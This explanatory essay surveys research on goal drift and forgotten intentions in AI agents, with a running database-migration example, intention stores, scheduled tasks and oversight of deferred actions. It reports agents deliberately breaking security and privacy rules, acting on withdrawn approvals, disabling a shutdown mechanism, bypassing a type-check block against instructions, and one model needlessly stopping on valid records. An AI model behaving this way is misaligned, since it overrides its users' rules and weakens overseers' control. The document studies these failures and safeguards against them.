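Agents sometimes depart from an instruction openly and give a reason. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule and then 12 programming requests in random order. One rule told the agent to skip a repeated identity check, which put efficiency ahead of security. The code included comments with arguments against the rule, some stronger than others. Other rules favoured security over efficiency, and further pairs of rules set privacy against usefulness and security against convenience. They tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and xAI's Grok Code Fast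 1, with ten runs in each condition.

GPT-5 mini and Haiku mostly broke rules that went against security or privacy, and seldom broke rules that favored either. In the efficiency example, GPT-5 mini broke the rule in every run by the ninth request. A program detected the violations, and a separate language model looked only for violations the agent had explicitly planned. The share of planned violations rose from zero at the start to 100% by the ninth request.

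Some cases in the same comparison look more like neglect. When the rule favoured convenience and the code contained no opposing comments, GPT-5 mini and Grok still broke the rule more often over time, but the language model found no matching plans. Saebo and colleagues suggest that the agents may simply have failed to follow the rule correctly.

GPT-5 mini had been among the most resistant models in the trading test, so resistance to drift depends on the competing goal and isn't a fixed property of a model. Grok drifted away from privacy and openly told the user that it was exporting records without anonymizing them.

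Cohen and Levesque's conditions might justify some of these departures. One set of instructions required raw personal data under an authorised agreement, but according to a later comment in the code, outside auditors had found this practice to be a critical violation. An agent that believed the comment would have grounds to think the reason for the rule no longer held. But anyone able to edit the code could have written the comment, so the agent should have asked before acting on it.

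### Long jobs with the newest models

The newest results come from *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, November 2026). Agents built three-dimensional browser games from written specifications, in runs that lasted hours and included several context compactions. A language model then reviewed a sample of operations from each quarter of a run and judged whether each one still served the task. The figures for the largest games are the percentages of sampled operations judged to serve the task.

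| Part of the run | Kimi K3 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 84.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Second quarter | 94.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Third quarter | 98.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Last quarter | 96.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Whole run, games of every size | 96.1 | 99.7 | 100 |

None of the models lost track of the goal as the work went on, and Kimi K3 did worst at the start. GPT-6.1 Sol did depart from its original plan. In the largest jobs, it followed the plan in 100% of operations in the first quarter and 91.4% in the last. Nearly all of the unplanned work still served the goal, and it typically covered features approved after the agent wrote the plan. A measure that treated the first plan as the goal would have counted that work as drift.

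Most of Kimi K3's violations were of instructions about how to work, such as starting to write code when told only to plan. Without these violations, its overall figure rises to 99.3%. Summaries of coding sessions also lose instructions about how to work far more often than product requirements.

These results are good evidence that current agents can stay on a large task through compaction, but the test was lenient. Nothing in it deliberately pushed the agent towards another goal, and no agent took over a bad record from another. Reviewing the operations an agent performed also can't reveal the ones it left out, and inaction was the more common form of drift in the trading test.

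### Does prospective memory explain drift?

Failures of prospective memory explain some of what these studies call drift. An agent that should change goals when its fund reaches $5 billion can miss the cue, and Menon and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini, unlike the newer models, didn't consistently identify the new goal after the switch. Failing to sell the old stocks also resembles omitting a deferred action. But an agent that has one goal throughout and gives in to a stream of emails has no deferred action to remember. Its goal applies at every step and is still in the context.

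Two other explanations fit that case better. One is priority, where the model puts a client's needs or security above its instructions. The planned violations in the coding study are the clearest evidence for this. However, a general tendency to rank the user above the original instructions doesn't predict drift well. When Menon and colleagues had a user directly contradict the assigned goal, Gemini 2.5 Flash usually obeyed the user, although it had resisted indirect pressure. Qwen3 kept to the assigned goal more often but drifted badly after takeovers.

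The other explanation is that the agent imitates the record, which fits the takeovers and the unannounced change of goal. Both explanations can also apply at once, since each time the agent gives in to an email, it adds an example that it can imitate in the next quarter.

A missing goal can also look like drift. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi (2026) removed the external record of an agent's plan, and the agent's score for abandoning the plan rose from 0 to 1. The score compared the agent's actions with a plan the software had worked out but never shown to the agent. An agent can hardly follow a plan it hasn't seen, so this is closer to forgetting. The score was defined in only two of the three runs without the record, and no agent in the wider study completed a level of any game.

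A researcher could distinguish the explanations by saving a run just before the agent departs from its goal and continuing several copies, each with one change. The table lists the expected results.

| Cause | Restate the goal | Remove the record of past actions | Ask for the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Behaviour recovers | Little change | The agent can't state it |
| Neglect | Behaviour recovers, perhaps briefly | Some improvement if the agent had too much to deal with | The agent states it correctly |
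| Imitation | Little change while the examples remain | Behaviour recovers | The agent states it, or infers another from its record |
| Priority | Little change unless the message says which goal comes first | Little change while the pressure remains | The agent states it and may give a reason for departing from it |

Researchers should ask about the goal in a separate copy of the agent, because the question reminds the agent of it. The answer alone is also ambiguous. GPT-4o mini's wrong answers might mean that it had come to rank profit higher, or that it inferred its goal from a long record of buying for profit.

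Removing past actions is difficult because the agent still needs to know the current state of the work. In the trading test, the researcher would delete the purchase history but leave the portfolio unchanged. If the agent then sold the old stocks, the purchase history was why it hadn't sold them before. If it bought the right stocks but still kept the old ones, imitation of its past actions couldn't be the reason, and the researcher would next try specifically instructing it to sell them.

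## Lists, timers and stores that hold intentions outside the model

Restating a neglected instruction can get an agent to follow it, but somebody has to remember to restate it. People use lists and alarms to avoid this problem, and psychologists have tested when such aids work.

### When reminders help people

Peper, Alakbarova and Ball (2022), in *Benefits From Prospective Memory Offloading Depend on Memory Load and Reminder Type*, had students count the syllables in words while also watching for cues. Some students had a reminder at the top of the screen throughout. The table shows the percentage of cues the students responded to correctly.

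| What the students had to remember | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 86 | 97 |
| Four words | 55 | 83 |
| One category, such as birds | 51 | 58 |
| Four categories | 11 | 47 |
| Closely related pairs of cue and action | 59 | 80 |
| Loosely related pairs of cue and action | 27 | 69 |

Reminders helped most when there was more to remember, though students with a single word had little room to improve.

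When the cues were words and categories, the reminder listed only the cues, which was enough because every cue called for the same key. In another experiment, each cue had its own action, and a reminder naming both raised performance from 30% to 67%. Performance was 24% when the reminder named only the cue. It was 46% when the reminder named only the action, which Peper and colleagues didn't count as a reliable improvement. An agent's list should probably name both the cue and the action.

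### Finished intentions that come back

People also repeat intended actions they have already carried out. Scullin, Bugg and McDaniel (2012), in *Whoops, I Did It Again*, asked 73 younger and 72 older adults to press Q whenever they saw either of two words, such as "corn" and "dancer". The researchers later told them that this task was finished. The two words then came up ten more times while the participants judged whether strings of letters were words.

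Among the older adults, 26% made at least one unneeded press, compared with 10% of the younger adults, although both groups had done the original task about equally well. The error was most common when the words stood out against a coloured screen and the ongoing task was the same as before. In that condition, older adults pressed Q for 44% of the cues and younger adults for 18%. In the other conditions, neither group pressed it for more than 8% of the cues.

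The differences remained when the researchers excluded people who might have misunderstood, so confusion doesn't explain the result. One participant believed the task was over, "but the habit had been formed". Scullin and Bugg, in *Failing to forget*, found the same error in about a quarter of participants.

A good aid therefore has to retire completed intentions as well as recall pending ones. An agent's context doesn't do this by itself, since Dana's request to hear about the test copy stays there after the agent has told her. If the agent runs the same test the next day, the same conspicuous cue will appear and could prompt it to tell her again. A store can record that the agent has told her, to prevent repetition, and stop listing the message as something to do.

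### The Prospective Intention Store

In September 2026, Zhao and Wu presented the Prospective Intention Store, in which the harness keeps a list of intentions for the model. Each record contains a cue, an action and a status (pending, done or cancelled). The harness runs four operations at every step.

Form turns new text into records. When Dana gives her instructions at 9:00, the model picks out each commitment and supplies its cue and action, and the harness saves the record as pending.

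Revise handles changes to pending intentions. Suppose Dana writes at 15:10 that the copying is running late and logging can stay off until 20:00. The model compares her message with the pending records and proposes a patch, which can reschedule an intention, replace its action or cancel it. Ordinary code then applies the patch.

Filter uses only ordinary code. It leaves out records that are done, cancelled or not yet eligible, and gives the model a short list of the rest. If the agent has to look up a cue, such as a confirmation in a ticketing system, the record stays on this list as a reminder to check for it.

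In Decide, the model can ask for such checks before it selects the actions that are due. The harness then marks those records as done. For the logging, the four operations produce this history:

| Time | Operation | Cue | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Form saves the instruction | 18:00 | Pending |
| 15:10 | Revise applies Dana's change | 20:00 | Pending |
| 18:00 | Filter leaves the record out | 20:00 | Pending |
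| 20:00 | Filter includes it and Decide selects it | 20:00 | Done |

If *P*ₜ is the store at step *t* and *V*ₜ is the evidence the agent has by then, the actions it should take are

*D*\*ₜ = {α : (φ, α, σ) ∈ *P*ₜ, σ = pending, and *V*ₜ satisfies φ}.

This due set depends on the errands the agent has recorded, whereas PM-Bench's depends on all the errands that exist. If Revise misses Dana's message at 15:10, the agent will switch logging on two hours early, even if every later operation works correctly.

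Dana's ban on deletions is a standing constraint with no cue, so the harness would have to keep it separately from the store.

The clock rule would also need to change. Filter matches clock times exactly, which works in PM-Bench because the simulated week always has a step when a timed errand is due. A real agent might be waiting for a command at 20:00 and take its next step at 20:07, so its rule should be "at or after 20:00".

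### What the store improved

Zhao and Wu ran four models through the PM-Bench week with and without the store. Gemma-E2B is a small Google model that can run on a personal device. In the table, the numbers of missed errands come from the published percentages, and the score is Set-F1.

| Model | Score (%) | Changed errands missed, of 9 | Errands from earlier days missed, of 7 | Minutes | Input tokens (millions) |
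|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 67.7 → 82.9 | 5 → 2 | 4 → 0 | 1.3 → 16.4 | 0.82 → 2.08 |
| Gemma-E2B | 4.2 → 66.2 | 9 → 7 | 6 → 2 | 1.7 → 4.7 | 0.90 → 1.23 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 57.4 → 70.1 | 8 → 3 | 6 → 2 | 1.7 → 6.5 | 0.73 → 1.48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.8 → 57.2 | 5 → 5 | 7 → 4 | 2.1 → 5.6 | 1.04 → 1.39 |

The store raised every model's score and reduced the number of errands lost between days. Changed errands remained difficult, especially for Gemma-E2B and Qwen3-8B. Revise depends on the model recognising that a message alters an existing record, which a small model may often fail to do.

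Gemma-E2B's jump probably reflects more than better memory. A score of 4.2% means it failed at nearly everything, including errands whose cue was visible, and Zhao and Wu note that long prompts exceed what this model can use reliably. The store replaces one large decision with several narrow questions about a short list, which could help a weak model even if it had forgotten nothing.

The store's advantage over earlier aids is smaller than it looks. DeepSeek-Chat's score is only about four points above GPT-5.4's best, and Qwen3-8B, the only model tested in both studies, did better with Liu and Gabriel's optional heartbeat than with the store. With only one simulated week, neither comparison settles which aid is better. Zhao and Wu did not test each operation separately, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from keeping records and how much from prompting the model to check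 hidden sources.

With the store, DeepSeek-Chat took roughly 12 seconds per step instead of one. The token counts leave out the extra calls that judge the records, so total token use is higher than the table shows. The delay matters little for an agent that spends hours copying a database, but an agent that takes hundreds of quick steps might need to run the four operations only when new information arrives.

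### PRO-MEMORY keeps the evidence

Bei and colleagues published PRO-MEMORY in November 2026. Each record contains a goal, an optional condition, a note of whether the intention is one-off or recurring, and links to the messages that support it.

When Dana changes the time, the Prospective Intention Store overwrites 18:00 with 20:00, while PRO-MEMORY keeps the original record and links her new message to it, so the model reads both messages when it considers whether to act. Overwriting gives the harness a simple time to check, but a mistaken patch replaces the correct cue. Keeping both messages makes such a mistake easier to correct, but the model has to work out the current instruction each time.

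At each step, the model selects a few pending intentions that the latest observation might affect. It then gives a judgement on each one:

- Act, if the evidence shows that the intention is due.
- Observe, if a specific fact is missing and the agent can look it up.
- Wait, if the time hasn't come.

The model can also judge that someone has already achieved the goal or that the user has withdrawn it. If Dana turns on logging herself, the agent can retire the intention without acting.

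When the model looks up the history behind an intention, the harness leaves out the latest observation, so one message can't be both the instruction and the evidence that it is time to act. The agent can still respond directly to an urgent request, because the part of the system that handles the current situation proposes its own actions. PRO-MEMORY adds actions from memory if there is room, and a final review can remove actions but not add them.

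A one-off intention stays pending until the harness issues the action, even if the model has judged that the logging is due but the harness had no room for the action at that step. The harness retires the record when it issues the command, so if the server rejects the command, the agent has to notice the error message and form a new intention. For Dana's database, it would be safer to retire the record only after checking that logging is on.

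### Results with and without feedback

On PM-Bench, PRO-MEMORY scored higher than every other method with four of five models. Among the other methods, RWM, in which a second agent watches the first and sends it reminders, scored highest in every case except Kimi K2.5, where T-Mem did.

| Model | No memory | Best rival | PRO-MEMORY | Feedback from the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.2 | 72.7 | 76.0 | Yes |
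| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.6 | 64.8 | 73.2 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 47.8 | 69.1 | 70.1 | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | 51.8 | 70.5 | 76.2 | No |
| GLM-4.7 | 42.2 | 72.2 | 70.7 | No |

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, PRO-MEMORY ran 57 of the 81 errands on time and RWM ran 52. But PRO-MEMORY, unlike the other systems, received the evaluator's feedback after each simulated day on what it had done right and wrong. It used this feedback to choose reminders for later days, such as one to check whether the cue had really occurred.

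Bei and colleagues tested the effect of this help in repeated runs with three models. On PM-Bench, PRO-MEMORY's average lead over the strongest rival was 3.9 points with feedback and 1.9 without it. At Sonnet's level of performance, 1.9 points is two or three errands over the whole week. So the system seems to have a small advantage of its own, and about half of its measured lead depends on having every step scored at the end of the day. An agent at work wouldn't normally get those scores, though Dana might tell it about a mistake.

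The other benchmark, ProactiveBench, shows an agent 233 events from people's coding and writing sessions. The agent receives no requests and has to decide whether to offer help. A separate model judges each decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 73.8% with PRO-MEMORY, 66.1% with RWM and 17.2% with no memory, on a measure that accounts for both unwanted offers and missed opportunities.

These scores exaggerate the improvement in judgement. The judge approved 156 of the agent's 233 decisions with no memory and 159 with PRO-MEMORY. Without memory, the agent hardly ever offered help, which lowers the combined score sharply even though silence was often right. With GPT-4o, the number of approved decisions rose from 138 to 164, a more convincing gain, but a plain search of past messages did just as well. Feedback made almost no difference on this benchmark. Since most of its events involve no earlier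 request, the benchmark is also a weaker test than PM-Bench of whether an agent will remember what Dana asked.

### Which parts of PRO-MEMORY matter?

Bei and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. When they removed its defining feature by discarding all pending intentions at every new event, Sonnet's score on PM-Bench fell by a surprisingly small 2.2 points and Haiku's by 1.9.

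One reason may be that PM-Bench gives the agent a menu, which often lets it choose correctly without having kept the intention. Losing pending intentions would probably do much more harm in work without a menu.

Replacing the linked evidence with the same amount of recent text had a larger effect on Haiku, lowering its score by 8.5 points and more than doubling its false-alarm rate. The messages behind an intention evidently helped it judge when to act, which the latest few messages often didn't do.

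Disabling retirement led to more false alarms with both models. This agrees with the human findings, but it doesn't directly test repeated actions, because PM-Bench removes completed errands from the menu. An agent with an unretired intention couldn't repeat the errand, but it could choose another by mistake, perhaps the next day's version of the same routine. A better test would leave completed errands on the menu and count how often the agent repeated them.

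### Do ordinary memory systems help?

The two papers' results seem to conflict on whether memory systems that store and retrieve past information help. Zhao and Wu found that all six of the systems they tested with DeepSeek-Chat did worse than a setup with no store. Bei and colleagues found that the setup without memory came last with every model on PM-Bench. The table compares DeepSeek-Chat's scores in the first study with the averages over five models in the second.

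| Setup | DeepSeek-Chat | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|
| No added memory | 67.7 | 47.9 |
| Plain search of past messages | 46.5 | 56.4 |
| A-Mem | 54.1 | 54.9 |
| MemoryOS, or an imitation of it | 58.3 | 56.1 |

A-Mem and MemoryOS scored about the same in both studies. The largest difference is in the baseline, most likely because "no memory" was defined differently in the two studies.

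Zhao and Wu's baseline agent had no store but could reason over the ongoing dialogue, including what the user had said earlier. Bei and colleagues describe an agent that receives the general instructions and, at each step, the current event and menu. They don't specify how much earlier dialogue the agent without memory keeps, but their results suggest little or none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 52.2% without memory, while the older Llama 3.3 scored 64.4% in Liu and Gabriel's baseline. It would be odd for the stronger model to do so much worse with the same information.

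The test that discarded pending intentions points the same way. Without memory, Sonnet ran 35 errands on time. Even if it had made no false alarms at all, its score would have been

(2 × 35) / (2 × 35 + 0 + 46) = 60.3%.

PRO-MEMORY still scored about 73.8% when no intention could last beyond the event in which it arose. It must therefore have run more errands, not just avoided false alarms. It probably did so using information from earlier text that the agent without memory lacked.

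If this is right, the findings are compatible. Retrieved notes are better than no history but worse than the full history, at least when the history is short enough for the model to use. In Zhao and Wu's baseline, DeepSeek-Chat received roughly 10,000 tokens per step, which fits easily in its context. A smaller model may have more trouble with that much text. Qwen3-8B scored 39.8% with the dialogue alone and between 40.6% and 52.5% with each of the six memory systems.

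To confirm the explanation, a researcher could give the same model either the current event or the full dialogue, and test each version with and without retrieved notes. The full dialogue would also have to grow long enough to require compaction, because that is when an agent moving a database would most need notes.

### Scheduled tasks and to-do lists in products

Current products offer simpler aids. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes tasks that run at a set time, monitor something for changes, or start when an event occurs in Gmail, Slack or GitHub. An event-triggered task has a trigger, a condition and a prompt, so it records a cue and an action much as an intention store does. The user can inspect, pause or delete it on a separate page.

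A monitoring task can use information from its previous runs and stop when a set condition is met. For example, if a user asks ChatGPT to tell them when a package arrives, it can check their email every hour. Recurring tasks run at most once an hour, even on paid plans, so the user may find out almost an hour late. A task triggered by an event avoids this delay, but only for events that the connected service supports.

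Claude Code can also repeat a prompt during a session. The user can set the interval, or the model can choose a delay of one minute to one hour after each check, with shorter waits while something is happening. According to Anthropic, the model may instead start a background script and receive each new line of its output, which avoids repeated checks. This would suit Dana's test copy, since the model could get the result as soon as the test finished. But if the session ends, Claude Code doesn't restart the script when the user resumes.

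Tasks scheduled inside a session have other limits too. Recurring tasks expire after seven days, so a forgotten one can't run forever. If several runs come due while the agent is busy, it gets one prompt when it becomes free, not one for each missed run. Recurring tasks can also start late by up to half their interval or 30 minutes, whichever is shorter, except for those that run every five minutes.

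For work that must outlast a session, Anthropic offers local tasks, which need the app open and the computer awake, and cloud tasks, which run even when the computer is off. Cloud tasks are more dependable as timers, but they can't access the user's local files. If the setting the agent must change at 18:00 is on Dana's own machine, a cloud task could start on time but be unable to change it.

A to-do list gives the model more responsibility. In Anthropic's version, the model adds an item as pending, marks it in progress when it starts work and completed afterwards, and deletes items it no longer needs. It usually makes a list for work with three or more steps but may skip one for short requests. The list helps the agent see what remains, but it doesn't alert the agent when an item is due at, say, 18:00. The model can also mark an item completed when the result is wrong.

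### What a timer fixes

Suppose the agent sets a one-time reminder for 18:00 with the prompt "switch logging back on". The table shows which failures this would prevent.

| Failure | Does the timer prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Compaction removes the instruction | Yes, if the prompt makes sense without the lost history |
| The agent doesn't check the time | Yes, if the program is running |
| The agent is busy at 18:00 | No, the prompt waits until its turn ends |
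| The agent puts speed before logging | No, it can read the prompt and leave logging off |
| Dana moves the time to 20:00 | No, unless someone also changes the timer |
| The agent never sets the timer | No |

A timer can make the change to 20:00 more dangerous, because an agent that overlooked Dana's second message will still be prompted at 18:00 to do what she no longer wants. Without the timer, it might have forgotten her first message too. The prompt should therefore include an instruction to check for later instructions before acting. A harness could also add the original request and any messages that mention logging, as PRO-MEMORY does.

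An agent can also lose an intention if its reminder is deleted before the task is done. In Claude Code, a one-time reminder deletes itself after it runs. If the model reads the prompt, turns to an urgent error and never returns to the logging, no timer remains to prompt it again. Recurring loops have a partial safeguard. If the model finishes a check without either scheduling the next one or ending the loop, Claude Code wakes it once more about 20 minutes later. A one-time reminder could have a similar safeguard, such as a second prompt at 18:10 that the agent cancels only after confirming that logging is on.

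A timer doesn't suit the temporary password, because nobody knows when the move will end. The harness could instead keep the job open while that item is pending. Anthropic documents a related command, /goal, which keeps a session working towards a condition. Dana could include removing the password in that condition, so that a report of a successful move wouldn't be enough to finish the job.

Even when a timer works and the agent responds correctly, the action may not happen on time. OpenAI says that a task may need the user's approval to send a message or change data in a connected app, and that it pauses until the user reviews the request. If Dana goes home at 17:30 and the request arrives at 18:00, logging could stay off all night. ChatGPT can also pause a task that has been inactive or whose chat the user has deleted.

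## Overseeing actions that an agent has put off

Most oversight of agents focuses on actions. A person approves a command, a program blocks one, or an investigator reads the log of what the agent did. An action that the agent put off and never took doesn't appear in that log, so an ordinary monitor may find nothing wrong if logging stays off all night because Dana went home before approving the change.

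Many safeguards are themselves pending intentions. Asking before a deletion, restoring the logging and reporting at the end protect Dana only if the agent later does them, so they can fail in the same ways as other deferred actions. The facts can also change between the approval and the action.

### What a promise depends on

Suppose the agent tells Dana that it will switch logging back on at 18:00. Her case for relying on this has four premises:

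1. The agent has recorded the commitment somewhere that will last.
2. It will notice when the action is due.
3. It will still have authority to act at that time.
4. Someone will see whether it acted.

The agent's reply is weak evidence that the record will last. It shows that the instruction was in the context when the model replied, but a later summary may omit both the instruction and the reply. An intention store that Dana can open is better evidence, and it lets her catch mistakes. For example, if she works in London in summer and the server keeps universal time, a task stored for 18:00 would run at 19:00 on her clock.

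The agent is more likely to notice the cue for some of her instructions than for others. The test report arrives without any checking, but the agent needs a timer for 18:00, and it may have no further step in which to remove the password once the move ends. Her confirmation that the old database can be deleted may never come. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) includes a test case for this situation, in which an agent waiting for evidence must record what will wake it, a deadline, and what to do if the deadline passes. For the old database, the record might be "wait for Dana until Friday noon, then keep the data and ask her manager". Without a plan for a missed deadline, a copy of the company's customer data could sit on an old server for months with its deletion marked as pending.

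The same work describes a case where a new agent takes over after the first one loses its permissions. The outstanding commitment must stay visible, but the new agent may not act on it until it has its own authority. Dana's second agent would therefore still see that someone has to remove the password, but would have to ask before doing so.

### When an approval goes out of date

Suppose the move takes longer than planned, and on Monday Dana approves deleting the old database on Thursday. On Wednesday, a colleague discovers that the billing program still writes to it. On Thursday the agent has a clear record of the task, a cue to do it and Dana's approval, but deleting the database would destroy three days of invoices.

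In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a similar example, in which someone approves a payment and the company then blocks the supplier. Their system, EffectMatch, ties each approval to the state of the data when the person gave it. Each approval also has an expiry time and can be used only once. Blocking the supplier changes the data, so the old approval no longer authorises the payment.

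Human review can lengthen the delay before an agent acts. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a budget of 10 credits with 9 already spent. While a person reviews a request for one credit, another request uses the last one. If the approval then takes effect without another check of the budget, spending reaches 11, although each decision was correct on the facts at the time.

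*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) measured how agents respond to such changes. Five models worked on 18 tasks and were told to make a change only while its approval and conditions still held. Partway through, the approval or one of the conditions changed. The agent either received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how many of 36 runs ended in an unauthorised change. For Claude Fable 5, it includes only the runs that Anthropic's service didn't refuse.

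| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

The agents weren't always at fault in the first column, because their ordinary tools could have revealed the change in only 14 of the 36 runs. Even in those 14, GPT went ahead in eight and Sonnet in nine.

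The notice worked very well for three of the models. Most of Qwen's remaining failures happened because it sent the change together with a preparatory step, before the notice could arrive. The status tool helped GPT, which checked it after the change in 34 of 36 runs. Sonnet checked in 12 and Qwen in none. PM-Bench's agents also seldom looked at hidden channels, and an approval that someone can withdraw without telling the agent is the same kind of hidden condition.

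So anyone who withdraws an approval should tell the agent directly, and the agent should check again before acting. Deciding how much to recheck is harder. *Matoi* (2026) points out that cancelling every approval after any change repeats work needlessly, while reusing an old approval can have consequences that nobody agreed to. Dana could narrow the check by stating what her approval depends on, for example that no program has written to the old database since Monday.

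### How small miss rates add up

To find a missed action, someone has to compare what happened with what was due. At time *t*, the commitments that need attention are

*M*ₜ = {commitments due by *t*} \ {commitments whose results someone has verified by *t*}.

The second set has to contain results as well as commands. EffectMatch classifies an outcome as matching the approval, differing from it, or indeterminate. An outcome is indeterminate if, for example, the agent sends a payment request and the reply gets lost. The payment may have gone through, so the agent could pay twice if it tries again.

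A good score on the main task doesn't show that the agent had approval for its changes either. In three tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, Santos-Grueiro withdrew approval just before the agent's first change. Four of the five models still made the change in every run, and the official scorer gave them full credit because it checked only the final database.

Checking matters more as commitments accumulate. If an agent misses 2% of them, and each miss is independent of the others, the chance that it keeps all 50 is

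(1 − 0.02)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

At a 2% miss rate, the agent has a 92% chance of keeping all four of Dana's instructions, which may seem acceptable for a single job. To have a 95% chance of keeping all 50 intentions, it would need a miss rate of about 0.1%. Even 2% is optimistic for difficult work, since agents with an intention store still missed far more than that on PM-Bench.

Real misses probably aren't independent. One bad summary can remove several instructions at once, so an agent with the same average miss rate would have more jobs with no misses than the formula predicts, and some with many.

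A second check can help a lot if it fails for different reasons than the agent does. If it catches 90% of misses in time to correct them, the miss rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, and there is a 90% chance that all 50 commitments succeed. If the same agent does the checking from the same faulty summary, it may catch none of the misses.

### Checklists in aviation and counts in surgery

Airlines have long relied on second checks. Dismukes (2007), in *Prospective Memory in Aviation and Everyday Settings*, describes the 1988 crash of Flight 1141 at Dallas-Fort Worth. The crew forgot to set the wing flaps and slats for take-off. A controller had unexpectedly moved the flight to the front of the queue, and the crew were hurrying through their checklist. When the engineer read out the item for the flaps, the first officer quickly replied, "Fifteen, fifteen, green light", which would have been correct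 if the flaps had been set. The warning system also failed, and 14 people died.

Forgetting a normal step was central to five of the 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that involved crew error. In all five, neither the other pilot nor the checklist caught the omission. Crews can also forget the checklist itself after an interruption.

These accidents can't show how often checklists work, because the omissions a checklist catches don't become accidents. Observing ordinary flights gives better evidence. In *Designing a Better Error Trap*, an article in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, Berman and Dismukes (2010) report on 60 flights by three airlines and conclude that checklists and monitoring are less effective than people generally assume. A checklist can still help, but it is a weak defence if people answer it from habit.

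Surgery has the same problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *When We Forget to Remember* describes a patient who returned to hospital weeks after an operation with forceps still inside. To prevent this, surgical teams count their instruments before and after surgery. The count doesn't rely on anyone's memory, so it reveals a missing instrument even if everybody is confident that none was left behind, though it can still fail if someone miscounts.

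Asking an agent "Have you switched logging back on?" is like the checklist item on Flight 1141, because the model can give the expected answer without checking. A program that reads the setting from the server is closer to a surgical count. It should run at a fixed time, so that the agent doesn't have to remember to start it, and report to Dana.

### Did the agent forget the rule or disregard it?

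Suppose a check finds that the agent deleted old tables without Dana's confirmation. Somebody has to find out why the agent broke the rule to wait for her, because a better record of that rule would help only if the agent had lost track of it.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls a harmful action a mistake if the system didn't realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the system knew it was going against the user's intent. The article lists ten cases of worrying behaviour for which investigators found a more innocent explanation. In one, models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. They stopped once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over finishing the problems.

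If the rule is missing from the model's input at the time of the deletion, the model may have forgotten it, but that isn't yet established. Salle and colleagues found that when the GPT models they tested broke a rule, it was usually after a summary had dropped that rule. But those models dropped most rules at almost every compaction, so the timing alone didn't show that losing the rule had caused the violation.

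If the rule is there, the investigator can ask a separate copy of the agent to state it, as when testing for drift. But a correct answer doesn't show that the rule influenced the agent's action.

The most useful test is to restore a missing rule and rerun the same step many times, as Chen did. The test needs many reruns because even if the agent never breaks the rule in 20 of them, its true violation rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence).

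If the violations continue, the investigator can change what the agent gains by breaking the rule. The article gives an example with Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI. The agent had to add a type checker (a program that finds one kind of coding error) and save its work, but existing errors blocked the save. In 13% of runs, it got around the block without fixing all the errors, against its instructions. It did this less often when there were fewer errors to fix. When the researchers asked what someone else should do in that position, it never recommended leaving the errors. The workaround therefore looked like avoidance of work rather than a misunderstanding. The agent didn't try to hide its work from a reviewer, and the researchers found no substantial evidence of misalignment, though they might have missed it.

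The equivalent test for the logging would vary how much it slows the copying. An agent that restores logging on time when it adds one minute, but leaves it off when it would add three hours, has probably prioritized speed over logging.

*Why did my model do that* reports that controlled changes like these were the most effective way to test possible explanations found by reading the model's reasoning. These tests require a full transcript and copies of the files as they were at the time. If the agent was using live services, an exact rerun may be impossible.

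### Requests in the prompt and limits in software

A request in the prompt, such as "ask me if anything looks odd", is easy to add and can cover situations that nobody has programmed for, but it relies on the model to comply. Even after Wang and colleagues restated the instruction to wait, their email agent sometimes deleted messages.

Models can also err in the other direction. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, the model saw a record, with a note on whether the record was still valid, and had to go ahead or stop. Qwen went ahead with 207 of 215 invalid records. GPT went ahead with only four, but it also stopped on all 54 valid records, asking for a further check that the test didn't allow.

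Software can enforce a limit regardless of what the model writes. In two programming tasks, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the agent's permission to publish to the live system but didn't tell the agent. When the service checked only the files, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to the live system in all 12 runs. When it also checked the permission, they published nothing to the live system. In 11 of the 12 runs, they followed their instructions and instead used a test system for which they had separate approval.

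The extra check typically took less than a millisecond. Designing it is harder, because someone has to identify every fact that an approval depends on and every route by which the agent could make the change. A rule that is too broad also blocks legitimate work. In one experiment, the software refused 16 changes across the five models because a field irrelevant to the request had changed.

Permission settings can stop an agent from deleting something, but they can't make it send a message. To guard against omissions, software has to perform the action itself or make the safe outcome the default. The table applies this to Dana's instructions.

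| Request to the agent | Version that software enforces | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tell Dana when the test copy passes | The test program sends the message | Someone has to set it up, and it can't judge whether the result is misleading |
| Switch logging back on at 18:00 | The server allows logging to be off only until 18:00 | Copying slows down if the job needs longer |
| Remove the temporary password | The password expires | The transfer fails if the move overruns |
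| Delete nothing until Dana confirms | The agent's account can't delete anything | The agent can't clear up its own temporary files |

If someone forgets to remove a permanent password, it leaves a security hole that people may not notice. Using an expiring password means that forgetting causes an interruption, which people will notice. Dana should still explain the limits in the prompt so that the agent can plan around them and ask for an extension in time.

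### Official guidance

In May 2026, six security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US issued joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Several of its recommendations apply to deferred actions:

- The people who design or operate the system should decide when an action needs human approval, and not leave that decision to the agent.
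- Software should check permissions each time the agent acts, because an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" decision from when the system started.
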